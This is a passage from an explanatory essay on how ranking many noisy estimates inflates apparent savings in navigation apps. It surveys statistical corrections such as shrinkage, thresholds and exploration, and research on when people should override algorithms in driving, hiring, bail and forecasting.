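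Systematic mistakes can cause this failure even when there are few candidates, as in Bastani and colleagues' example, which had only two towns. In such cases, reducing the number of options gives little protection, and neither does testing the model on more cases of the kind it already predicts well.

Whether anyone discovers the failure depends largely on whether an independent measurement is available. In drug screening, the researchers could inspect the top molecules and have them tested, so they learned that the ranking had failed and why. The dispute over refugee placement remains partly unresolved after eight years because so few past placements match the algorithm's choices. Trading falls between these cases because later returns do test a strategy, but it can take years to tell a bad strategy from an unlucky one.

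A measurement also has to be independent of the error it is meant to detect. Splitting the data in half protects against chance errors but not against a mistake that appears in both halves, and a large reward model can't reveal faults that it shares with a small one. Laboratory tests don't have this weakness, since a fault in a docking program that inflates a molecule's score doesn't change how the molecule binds in a test tube.

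A navigation app's ordinary errors resemble the luck in a backtest, its glitches resemble docking artefacts, and its estimates for quiet streets are based on too little data, as are the predictions for rare placements. Drivers test the app's recommendations unusually quickly and cheaply, but they seldom test the routes it rejects. A chemist, by contrast, can order the molecule ranked 100,000th and test it alongside the one ranked first.

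## Corrections inside the algorithm

A navigation company can't time every route its app rejects, but it can correct its estimates before ranking them, check the leading routes again, or send a few drivers down roads it knows little about. These remedies mostly work against ordinary errors. Few of them keep the app from choosing a route because of a glitch, and some make that more likely.

### Shrinkage

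Smith and Winkler proposed their own cure for the optimizer's curse. As *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* relates, the analyst sets a prior for each option, uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimate, and ranks the options by the result. If the true times and the errors both follow bell curves, the rule is

corrected estimate = *m* + *w* × (*e* − *m*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

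Here *e* is the app's estimate, *m* is the prior's average, *τ* is the standard deviation of true times around that average, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the app's errors.

Suppose an app estimates that a side street will take 27 minutes, with an error of 6, and such streets usually take 35 minutes, with a spread of 5. Then *w* = 25 / (25 + 36) = 0.41, and the corrected estimate is 35 − 0.41 × 8 = 31.7 minutes. A freeway reliably estimated at 30 minutes is now the better choice, though the side street would still be faster about one time in three.

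The next table changes only the size of the error.

| Error for the side street | Weight on the app's estimate | Corrected estimate | Estimate needed to beat a 30-minute freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 27.3 minutes | 29.8 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 74% | 29.1 minutes | 28.2 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 41% | 31.7 minutes | 22.8 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 15% | 33.8 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

With an error of 12 minutes, the app would have to show an absurdly short time before the side street deserved a recommendation.

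A company can get the prior this method needs from its own data. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025), a paper on product experiments, describes the usual approach, empirical Bayes, which calculates *m* and *τ* from all the estimates together. If the estimates for a thousand side streets average 35 minutes with a variance of 61, and errors account for 36 of that variance, the remaining 25 must come from real differences between the streets.

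This correction works only if the streets are of the same kind. Suppose half of them are through streets, which average 31 minutes, and half end in a slow junction and average 39, with a spread of 3 minutes within each group. The overall average and spread are still 35 and 5, so the app still corrects an estimate of 27 minutes to 31.7. An app that distinguished the groups would correct the same estimate to 30.2 for a through street and 36.6 for a street with a slow junction. For this reason, *Learning Across Experiments and Time* considers the standard method unsuitable for mixed collections.

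According to *Valuing Winners*, the estimated spread is also unreliable when there are few options, and shrinkage can underrate an option that really is far better than the others. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) points out that testing more options helps, because each test also improves the prior for the rest, but that old results may be a poor guide to a product that has since improved. A prior for side streets would likewise need replacing after a city installed speed bumps.

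With the right prior, shrinkage eliminates the optimizer's curse. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove this for cases where the true values and the estimates vary together, as when a company tests many product changes and adopts the ones that look best. In their counterexample, a company tests a single change repeatedly and counts only the tests that the change passes. An app would make the same mistake if it judged a street only by the days when the street looked fast.

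### Glitches and mixture models

The formula always removes the same share of the gap between the estimate and the prior. If a glitch makes the side street appear to take 7 minutes, the corrected estimate is 23.5 minutes, and the street still appears clearly faster than the freeway. A larger glitch makes it appear even faster.

Mudd and colleagues at Meta change the formula by letting the assumed spread of true values grow with the estimate, so the correction shrinks towards zero as the estimate becomes more extreme. This preserves the largest effects in product experiments, where Meta assigns users at random and can calculate the ordinary error. A navigation app needs the opposite to protect against glitches, a correction that grows as the estimate becomes more extreme.

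A mixture model treats each reading as either good or bad. *Data analysis recipes* (2010), a guide to fitting models, explains that the analyst must supply a prior probability that a reading is bad, and the average and variance of bad readings. *Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas* (2026) uses a version it credits to Box and Tiao. This version assumes that each measurement of a hot plasma comes either from a bell curve with the instrument's stated error or, with a small probability, from a much wider one. The program then calculates the chance that each measurement is an outlier and reports that chance as a warning.

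To apply this to the side street, suppose that 1 percent of estimates have an error of 60 minutes instead of 6. The table compares the three methods, in minutes.

| App's estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Mudd and colleagues' method | Mixture model | Chance of a glitch in the mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 31.7 | 31.9 | 31.7 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 26.8 | 20.1 | 27.1 | 3% |
| 7 | 23.5 | 11.2 | 28.3 | 42% |
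| 3 | 21.9 | 6.9 | 32.6 | 83% |

Under the mixture model, the side street beats the freeway only if its estimate is between about 6 and 23 minutes. Below that range, the model gives the estimate little weight and its prediction moves back toward the prior.

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, by O'Hagan and Pericchi, reviews proofs that heavy-tailed models can settle a conflict between two sources of information by rejecting the one with the heavier tail. The mixture model gives the errors a heavy tail, so it rejects the estimate, while Mudd and colleagues give the true values a heavy tail, so their method rejects the prior. An app that used a mixture model would therefore also need a heavy tail for real savings, or it would dismiss the hour-long jams that make a detour worth taking. O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the proofs don't yet cover models as complex as those in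 everyday use.

The result also depends on the assumed rate and size of glitches, which a company would have to infer from faults it had already found. Even a perfect mixture model would have missed the collapsed bridge in Hickory, because the estimate there looked ordinary.

### Penalties and thresholds

An app could do without a prior by adding a penalty to each estimate in proportion to the standard deviation of its error. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the side street scores 27 + 6 = 33 and the freeway 30 + 1 = 31, so the app picks the freeway. With half that penalty, the scores are 30 and 30.5, and the app picks the side street. Somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and the data for a single trip aren't enough to determine the right one.

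The penalty always counts against a little-known road, even one that already looks slow. If the app estimates the side street at 38 minutes, shrinkage lowers this to 36.2, but the full penalty raises it to 44. The penalty should therefore affect only the ranking, not the displayed arrival time. Waze used a crude version that added five seconds for each junction on a new road, regardless of how uncertain the road's travel time was.

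Adding a penalty for estimated error does little against glitches. If a glitch makes the side street appear to take 3 minutes and the app's estimated error is 6 minutes, the street's score is 9 minutes, which is still low enough for the app to choose it.

An even simpler correction is to require a minimum saving, so that the app reroutes a driver only if the new route appears faster by some fixed amount. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the true saving from a side street changes daily, with an average of −3 minutes and a standard deviation of 6. The app's errors are 6 minutes for the side street and 1 minute for the freeway. The side street is faster on 68 of 220 commutes.

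| Minimum claimed saving | Detours taken | Detours that were slower | Faster detours missed | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 32 | 20 | 108 minutes |
| 3.1 minutes | 52 | 16 | 31 | 130 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 38 | 10 | 39 | 123 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 14 | 2 | 56 | 74 minutes |

The best threshold halves the number of false detours and increases the total time saved by a fifth. A threshold of 10 minutes eliminates nearly all false detours, but the driver misses so many good ones that she would do better with no threshold. Even the best threshold saves her only half of the 261 minutes she would save with perfect estimates.

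A threshold also increases the number of minutes by which the remaining predictions overstate the savings. With no minimum, the app predicts an average saving of 5.8 minutes and the driver saves 1.4. With a minimum of 10 minutes, it predicts 13.7 and she saves 5.2. Mudd and colleagues describe the same effect in product experiments, where the bias among the winners grows with the threshold and with the noise.

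The claimed saving required for a switch should vary by road, because some estimates have larger errors than others. In the shrinkage example, a side street needed a claimed saving of 7.2 minutes when the error in its estimate was 6 minutes, but only 0.2 minutes when the error was 1 minute. The required saving should also depend on how hard it is to switch. Palko would have had to force his way across traffic to reach the exit, which is a reason to require a larger saving mid-trip than before leaving home.

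A high minimum predicted saving does harm when the errors are glitches. In the earlier example with no real jams, a driver who acted only on predicted savings above 10 minutes would have acted mostly on glitches.

### Second estimates

Sample splitting, the correction from the refugee example, uses half the data to make a choice and the other half to evaluate it. Cross-fitting then swaps the halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two results.

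Suppose two routes take 30 and 33 minutes, and the app's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. If the app uses all its data both to choose a route and to estimate its time, the chosen route takes 30.9 minutes on average, but the app shows 28.9. If it chooses with half the data and estimates the time with the other half, the time it shows is right on average. But each half is noisier, so the app picks the slower route 35 percent of the time instead of 30, which adds about ten seconds to the average trip. Sample splitting still fails if both halves share a mistake, as when readings from quieter hours make a side street look fast in both.

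Van Hasselt's double Q-learning uses a similar idea at every step. The program keeps two sets of values, learned from different experiences. It picks the next action with the highest value in one set, but uses the other set's value for that action. In the earlier example of ten worthless actions, the highest value in one set is still inflated, but the other set's value for the same action averages zero. When the actions differ in worth, the method tends to underestimate the value of the best one, because the program sometimes picks a worse action.

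A navigation app can get its second estimate from newer data. *Adaptive Probing Policies for Shortest Path Routing*, a paper by Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues for the 2020 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, describes a two-stage routing engine. Machine-learning models predict the travel times of candidate routes, and a separate traffic server holds more accurate and more recent times. Every query to the server delays the answer to the driver, so the engine can't check every prediction.

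Bhaskara and colleagues' method turns the predictions into a range of likely times for each route. It then checks routes one at a time, choosing the check that should help most in finding the fastest route. After every check, it adds up the chances that each unchecked route beats the best time found so far, and it stops when the total falls within a set risk limit. If the best checked route takes 30 minutes and three others have chances of 4, 3 and 2 percent of beating it, the total is 9 percent. The method would stop there if the limit were 10 percent but continue if it were 1 percent. They prove that, for independent routes, the average number of checks exceeds the minimum possible by a factor that grows only slowly with the number of routes.

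Real routes aren't independent, because congestion on one pushes drivers onto others. To account for this, the researchers first check the route that would be fastest on empty roads. In New York data based on about 700 million taxi trips from 2010 to 2013, the times of the other routes were only weakly related after this check, with an average correlation of 0.11.

In a test on 1,000 pairs of starting points and destinations, using historical averages alone found the fastest candidate in 565 cases. The method found it in 966 cases with a risk tolerance of 10 percent, and in all 1,000 with a tolerance of 1 percent.

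| Candidate routes | Average queries at 10% risk | Average queries at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.42 |
| 20 | 2.43 | 3.67 |
| 30 | 2.95 | 5.03 |
| 40 | 4.02 | 9.54 |

This is the most encouraging result for any remedy tested on road data, but the test conditions were favorable. The remedy was compared with historical averages, a weak baseline because real apps also use live speeds. Every query was also assumed to return the true travel time, calculated from hourly average speeds. On a street where no phone has passed for half an hour, the traffic server may have no newer data than the prediction used. Bhaskara and colleagues also show that if the predictions can be wrong in arbitrary ways, nobody can be sure of finding the fastest route without checking every one.

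Checking only the recommended route would take less work. It would reveal a jam that had formed on the side street since the last reading, but it would miss any good route that the app had underrated.

### Correcting a whole procedure

Iyengar and colleagues designed the Optimizer's Information Criterion to estimate how much a program understates the loss from the decision it has picked. Suppose a program predicts every trip time as the average of 10 past trips, and that trip times have a variance of 16. The squared error averages 14.4 on those 10 trips but 17.6 on new ones, because the prediction is partly fitted to chance variation in the old trips. The criterion estimates this gap, here 3.2, from how strongly each observation affects both the decision and its loss, and adds it to the program's original estimate. In the test with 40 assets, the criterion identified the best amount of hedging.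 Splitting the data into five parts overstated the losses, because each decision used less data, and leaving out one observation at a time worked about as well as the criterion but required 100 further optimizations. The criterion needs only one optimization, though the analyst must know the mathematical form of the loss and of the decision rule. It also assumes that past data are representative of the future, so it doesn't correct for changes such as a bridge collapse.

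Distributionally robust optimization considers every probability distribution of travel times sufficiently close to the recorded data, calculates each route's average time under the worst of them, and picks the route whose worst-case average is lowest. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) compare methods that keep "out-of-sample disappointment" as rare as the user demands. For a route, disappointment means a true average time above the predicted one. They prove that the least pessimistic of these methods is a robust one that measures closeness by relative entropy. The time it adds to a route's estimate is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the recorded times, so it acts much like an uncertainty penalty. A route with recorded times of 25, 30 and 35 minutes gets a larger addition than one with times of 29, 30 and 31. The proof assumes that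 the observations are independent and come from the distribution that will apply to the trip, so it does not cover midday readings used for a trip at 5 p.m.

### Matching the correction to the goal

*Valuing Winners* distinguishes three goals that call for different corrections. Suppose an app shows 26 minutes for a route that takes 33, and the fastest route takes 30. A driver who wants to know when she will arrive cares about the 7-minute gap between the estimate and her route's true time. Someone who wants to know how good the best route is cares about the 4-minute gap between the estimate and the fastest route's true time. A driver who only wants to choose well cares about the 3 minutes she lost by not taking the fastest route, which the paper calls regret. Regret equals the first gap minus the second.

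The paper compares corrections in simulated experiments with two options and between 20 and 100 people. When the options were equally good, cross-fitting removed the average bias best for both kinds of prediction. When they differed moderately, cross-fitting and the bootstrap both worked well. The bootstrap draws many random samples from the data, measures how much the winner's value is inflated in them, and subtracts that amount. When the options differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate was best, because selection had hardly inflated it.

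The uncorrected estimates were best for choosing an option whenever the options differed at all. They also had the lowest regret in simulations modelled on the testing platform Optimizely, with two to ten options, most of which had no effect.

Shrinkage improved the choice in the side-street example but not in the simulated experiments, because the experiments divided people equally among the options. That made the estimates about equally reliable, so shrinkage left their order unchanged. Estimates for a freeway and a side street aren't equally reliable, so shrinkage can change their order. A company that followed the advice for experiments and never corrected its rankings would keep sending drivers down the streets it knew least about.

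*Valuing Winners* also warns against too much caution. When a company compares a new version of a product with a well-tested one, removing the bias can make the estimate too variable to show whether the new version is better. Managers may then reject a real improvement because the margins of error are too wide. A driver's usual route, like the well-tested product, has the advantage of familiarity, and an app that required near-certainty before recommending a detour would leave her in jams she could have avoided.

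### Deliberate exploration

Corrections can keep drivers off a little-known street, but then the app collects no more data about it. The remedy is to send some drivers there on purpose. Exploration methods often favour uncertain options, which is the opposite of what an uncertainty penalty does. Thompson sampling, for example, picks each option with a probability equal to its current probability of being the best. In the shrinkage example, it would at first send about a third of drivers down the side street.

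A smaller test could be enough. The street's corrected estimate is 1.7 minutes longer than the freeway's, so ten test drivers would lose about 17 minutes in total on average. There is a one-in-three chance that the street is actually faster, in which case it would save each driver 2.5 minutes on average. If ten trips are enough to show which route is faster and 200 app users make this journey daily, the expected benefit is 200 × 0.33 × 2.5, or about 165 minutes a day. With only two such users a day, it would take more than ten days to recover the time lost in the test, and the street's travel time might change before then.

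*Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) reports that using shrinkage between rounds of an experiment makes finding the best option more likely and reduces losses during the experiment. With shrinkage, a street with a lucky first result gets fewer further trials. Results from one street also improve the prior for similar streets.

The test burdens the ten drivers but mostly benefits others, since the ten may never travel that way again. The people who live on the street get extra traffic whatever the result. A company could ask for volunteers, or learn from drivers who use the street anyway. If it tests people without telling them, the app is no longer giving each driver its best estimate, which is what the commenter under Palko's post suspected.

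The calculation also assumes that a bad route delays a driver by a few minutes. A muddy road can delay a driver for hours, and at the bridge in Hickory the first test driver could have died. When the data suggest that a road is impassable, the app needs information from someone who can already see the road, rather than from sending another car down it.

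## Common-sense checks by people

A driver can see things that are missing from the app's data, such as rain on a dirt road or a "road closed" sign lying on its side. Her common-sense check is valuable when it uses knowledge the app did not use. Otherwise she is only replacing the app's estimate with her own, which is often worse. Studies of judges and hiring managers suggest that this is common.

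### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a good check in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data used to build it. Anyone who knows about the leg should therefore ignore the prediction.

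In the same book, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared formulas with the judgement of clinicians, and the formulas almost always did at least as well. People tend to treat too many things as broken legs. The professor may look tired or have disliked the last film he saw, and a friend who adjusts the prediction for every such reason will probably do worse than the formula. A real broken leg differs from these reasons because it is easy to confirm and leaves little doubt about the outcome.

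A washed-out bridge is a broken leg in this sense, but a feeling that side streets are slow usually isn't, because the app may already have allowed for that. In the earlier shrinkage example, side streets took 35 minutes on average and the app's error was 6 minutes. Suppose the raw estimate for one street is 20 minutes and the app corrects it to 28.9, which is still faster than a 30-minute freeway. If the driver knows the 35-minute average and makes the same correction again, she counts that fact twice, gets 32.5, and rejects a detour that would have saved her about a minute on average. Her correction would be right if the app displayed raw estimates, but she can't tell from the screen whether it does.

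Data analysts have a rule of thumb, called Twyman's law after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Whether such figures are usually wrong depends on how common real surprises are, as the glitch calculation showed, but the rule is a good guide to which figures to check first.

Common-sense checks work badly if people check only the surprises they dislike. An analyst who rechecks disappointing results but accepts pleasing ones will miss errors that make results look better than they are. Similarly, a driver who questions the app only when it tells her to leave the freeway will never catch an error that makes a jammed freeway look clear.

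### Questions for the driver

*Is there a known cause for the saving?* A claimed saving of 15 minutes needs an explanation, such as a crash or a football match. In the earlier example with real jams, a crash report on the radio made a glitch very unlikely. Hearing no report is much weaker evidence, because the radio mentioned only half of real jams. It raises the chance of a glitch from about a third to about half, and the driver should still take the detour.

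*Is the road passable in this weather?* A detour can be impassable even when the driver knows what caused the jam, as the muddy detour near Denver airport showed. The app may lack data on whether the road has a hard surface, whether it has rained there since the last car passed, or how much clearance her car has. She should also consider whether she could turn around, since on a road one car wide she may have to reverse a long way.

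*Does a second source agree?* Checking Apple Maps or Waze would have exposed the false closures in Germany in 2025. But agreement is weak evidence if both sources use the same data. Suppose a reported jam has a one in three chance of being a glitch, and a second app confirms 90 percent of real jams. If the second app repeats only 5 percent of the first app's glitches, its agreement lowers the chance of a glitch to about 3 percent. If it uses the same data supplier and repeats 80 percent of the glitches, the chance is still 31 percent. A resident or the police may know less about traffic in general than any app, but their errors are unlikely to match the app's.

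*How much time would I lose if the app is wrong?* If a detour saves *s* minutes when the road is good and loses *L* minutes when it is bad, it is worth taking only if the chance of a bad road is below *s* / (*s* + *L*). The table gives that limit for several cases.

| Saving if all goes well | Bad road costs 30 minutes | Bad road costs 3 hours | Bad road costs 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1 in 11 | 1 in 61 | 1 in 1,921 |
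| 10 minutes | 1 in 4 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 577 |
| 20 minutes | 2 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 289 |

On a paved suburban street, the worst likely outcome is a slow trip, so a driver can accept a fairly high chance of error to save 3 minutes. An unfamiliar dirt road in the rain could strand her for four days, which is about 1,900 times as long as the time saved. She would have to be sure that fewer than one such road in 1,900 would strand her, and nobody can be that sure from a phone screen. The limit is even lower if the road could kill her. Someone with 40 years left has about 21 million minutes, so by this crude measure a 3-minute saving justifies at most a one in 7 million risk of death.

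An automatic threshold could require a larger time saving before the app recommends an uncertain road, but someone would have to record that the road was dirt, which the driver can often see just by looking out of the window.

Checking also leads people to refuse good detours. Suppose an app offers 1,000 detours, of which 995 save 3 minutes each and 5 add 3 hours each. A driver who takes them all saves 995 × 3 − 5 × 180 = 2,085 minutes. If her check catches four of the five bad detours, it saves her another 720 minutes, but she loses 3 minutes for every good detour she refuses. The check saves her time overall only if she refuses fewer than 240 of the 995 good ones.

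### When drivers don't check

Journalists sometimes use the phrase "death by GPS" for disasters in which a driver was relying on a navigation device. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of these disasters. Several police departments and two American safety agencies confirmed that no official database of them existed, so the researchers used a method from public health to build one from newspaper reports.

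They searched the LexisNexis news archive for articles in English from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant ones. After removing opinion columns and duplicate accounts, they had 158 separate incidents. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then classified each incident by what happened and what part the technology played.

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
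| A crash | 90 | 57% |
| The vehicle got stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| A long detour, such as to the wrong town | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespassing | 5 | 3% |

In all, 52 people died, including two children. More than half of the crashes involved only one vehicle, compared with 15 percent in a representative sample of American crashes. The most common kind was a vehicle hitting a wall, building or guardrail on a road that was too narrow for it.

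The articles gave enough detail to identify a technological cause in about 120 cases. In 64, the map had the road but lacked correct information about it. The width, surface or other physical features were missing or wrong in 30 cases, and the height of a bridge or tunnel in 17. A road that was missing from the map or wrongly drawn played a part in only 5 cases, and a temporary blockage in only 3. Physical features are the facts a driver is best placed to check, because she can see that a road is narrow or unpaved even if the map doesn't record it.

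In an incident that closely matches the problem of false savings, a British couple and their children followed their navigation device onto an unsealed road in the Australian outback because they thought it was offering a significant shortcut. Torrential rain had turned the road to mud, and they were stranded for four days. In Nevada, a Canadian couple chose their device's "shortest path" option, which included a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. That route may really have been the shortest, so better estimates alone wouldn't have protected them.

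Strandings were more common than expected on dirt roads and in severe weather. Lin and colleagues conclude that routing software should consider the weather and the type of vehicle, so that it doesn't send a saloon car down a dirt road after heavy rain. They expect little from general warnings telling drivers to pay attention, which research on software design has found ineffective.

We can't judge from these figures how dangerous navigation apps are, because newspapers are more likely to report fatal incidents, nearly all the articles came from five English-speaking countries, and nobody knows how many trips ended safely or how many disasters the devices prevented. A bad route also didn't cause every death. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Opening a second app while driving to check the first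 adds to that danger, so it's safer to check before leaving or have a passenger do it.

Where the articles showed whether the driver was local, 78 percent of the drivers were not. This is partly because people use navigation more when they are away from home. But visitors are also the least able to check a route against their own knowledge. One woman who drove into a swamp said she had assumed the road was fine because she didn't know the area.

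### Do people follow machines too readily?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. The woman in the swamp seems to be a clear case, but a collection of disasters can't show how common the tendency is, because it leaves out every driver who saw the water and stopped.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright's study of American bail judges, measures the influence of advice more directly. It uses a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The judges may still have been thinking for themselves. Albright argues that a recommendation may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice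 may expect less blame if the person commits another crime.

In laboratory studies, people often give an algorithm's advice too little weight. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the advice. In another, by Green and Chen, advice made people more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

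*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) explains the terms researchers use for both tendencies. In algorithm aversion, people discount an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is better than the human alternative. In algorithm appreciation, people without special expertise give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. A driver could show both by trusting the app completely in an unfamiliar city and ignoring it at home because of one bad detour.

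### What overrides cost

An override is a person's decision not to follow an algorithm's recommendation. To find out whether overrides help, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the person had followed the recommendation.

**Hiring.** Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies had introduced an online test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers could see the rating but were free to ignore it. Half of new workers left within 99 days, so the main measure of success was how long people stayed.

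The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, and workers hired with it stayed about 25 percent longer than the researchers would have expected without it. The researchers then looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over a yellow or green one. On average, the 445 managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made, but some made many more than others.

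Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers, although they should have hired better ones if they made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. Workers stayed about 6 percent less time for each standard deviation by which their manager's exception rate was higher. The estimates also imply that testing lengthened stays by about 45 percent at locations one standard deviation below the average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at locations one standard deviation above it.

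The study's main weakness is that the researchers couldn't see job offers. If all the green applicants turn down the job, a manager who hires someone with a lower rating looks as if he has overruled the test. The result still held among applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. The researchers also compared red applicants whom managers hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants from the same pool whom managers passed over at first and hired later. The applicants who were first passed over stayed 12 to 14 percent longer.

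Exceptions brought no sizeable gain in output per hour in the data available for about a quarter of the hires, so there is little sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. The study's findings may not hold for skilled jobs, where an interview may reveal more. The managers also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

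The optimizer's curse is one possible explanation for the managers' poor results. An interview, like the test, gives a noisy estimate of how well an applicant will perform. A manager who hires the red applicant with the most impressive interview is trusting a high estimate, which luck on the day may have inflated, over a test designed to predict performance.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 decisions by 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

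A detained defendant can't commit misconduct, so the records don't show what would have happened if the judge had released him, just as an app has no travel time for a route nobody drove. The researchers got around this by using the court's nearly random assignment of judges within each shift. All the judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released nearly everyone. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent and estimated that 14.7 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct if released.

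They repeated this for defendants below each risk score and so learned how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of people as each judge. Without that adjustment, a strict judge would look skilled just because she released few people.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar for different kinds of misconduct, which makes it less likely that the judges were pursuing another goal.

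**Sales forecasts.** Overrides did better in a study of demand forecasting at four companies, where planners adjust the software's first forecast for things such as a coming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies.

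Large adjustments tended to improve forecasts the most, while small ones often made them worse. This is probably because planners made large changes when they knew about a specific event and small ones when the forecast just looked slightly wrong. An earlier working paper from the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reviews experiments that support this. Adjustments tend to help when people have reliable information about an event that the statistical forecast left out. But people also adjust forecasts when they have no such information, partly because they see patterns in noise. In one experiment, they kept doing so even though a screen showed that it was costing them money.

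The three manufacturers in the project adjusted between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts. Exceptional events can hardly have been that common, so many of these changes were probably tinkering.

Upward adjustments were also much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism. A driver who is late for work has a similar reason to believe that a route will save a lot of time.

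In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), when people decided how much stock to order, they improved on a large language model's recommendations. They often departed from its advice just after demand had jumped. For a blazer, they ordered less than the model advised in summer and more as demand rose towards autumn.

The model had the same sales data as the people and could in principle have accounted for the seasons, but the people made better use of the information. A check can therefore help even when the algorithm has the relevant fact, if it gives that fact too little weight. Ordering blazers is a favourable case, though, because most people already know when others buy them.

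### Who overrides well

The good and bad judges in the bail study had similar backgrounds and years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. The one notable difference in their careers was that the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The good judges and the less skilled ones differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the good judges said they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little weight to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted, which predict a good deal.

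The less skilled judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, which didn't reduce misconduct. A driver who gets stuck on one detour and then refuses every detour for a month makes the same mistake.

Irrelevant characteristics also influence overrides in sentencing. *Man and machine* cites Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from an algorithm's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants.

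Limiting overrides to skilled people is difficult because they are hard to pick out. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. A driver has far less data about herself, and since she never times the detours she refuses, years of experience may teach her little about whether she was right to refuse them.

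A driver can still judge her reason for overriding the app before she does so. "That road floods" is a specific fact she can check, unlike "The app is always doing this." Palko's observation that the freeway was clear was also specific.

### Why drivers leave the recommended route

Drivers often leave an app's route for reasons that have little to do with errors. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan. They filmed the road and the app's screen, then interviewed the drivers. Drivers left the recommended route at least once on 53 of the trips.

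Many drivers preferred routes they already knew, especially for commuting, and used the app's route mainly when a trip was urgent. They also left the app's route when it used unfamiliar roads, when they thought a road was unsuitable for driving, or when the directions didn't seem to reflect local knowledge or didn't match their own experience.

Some of these reasons are much better checks than others. A driver may know that a road is too narrow, or that a market blocks it on Saturdays, when the app's data doesn't include this. Unfamiliarity alone isn't evidence that a road is slow, but a driver who misses a turning on an unfamiliar street may take longer to recover. Preferring a familiar road may also be reasonable if the driver would rather drive for two more minutes than concentrate on many turnings.

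The sample is too small, and drawn too heavily from two countries, to show how often drivers in general deviate from the route. The researchers also didn't set out to measure whether deviating saved time.

### How much the apps help on average

A driver who overrides the app too often gives up whatever benefit it brings. The best available estimate of that benefit comes from a study listed on Google Research's page for Preston McAfee, an economist at the company. The study simulated individual vehicles in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps saves its users an average of 6.5 percent of their travel time. The average was 12.5 percent for users whose original route differed from the one the app found.

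On a 30-minute commute, 6.5 percent is about two minutes a day, or roughly seven hours over 220 commutes. A commuter who never left her usual route would lose about that much time, if the figure applied to her. Based on the two percentages, the app also seems to have changed the route on about half of the driving, since it could save time only on trips where it changed the route.

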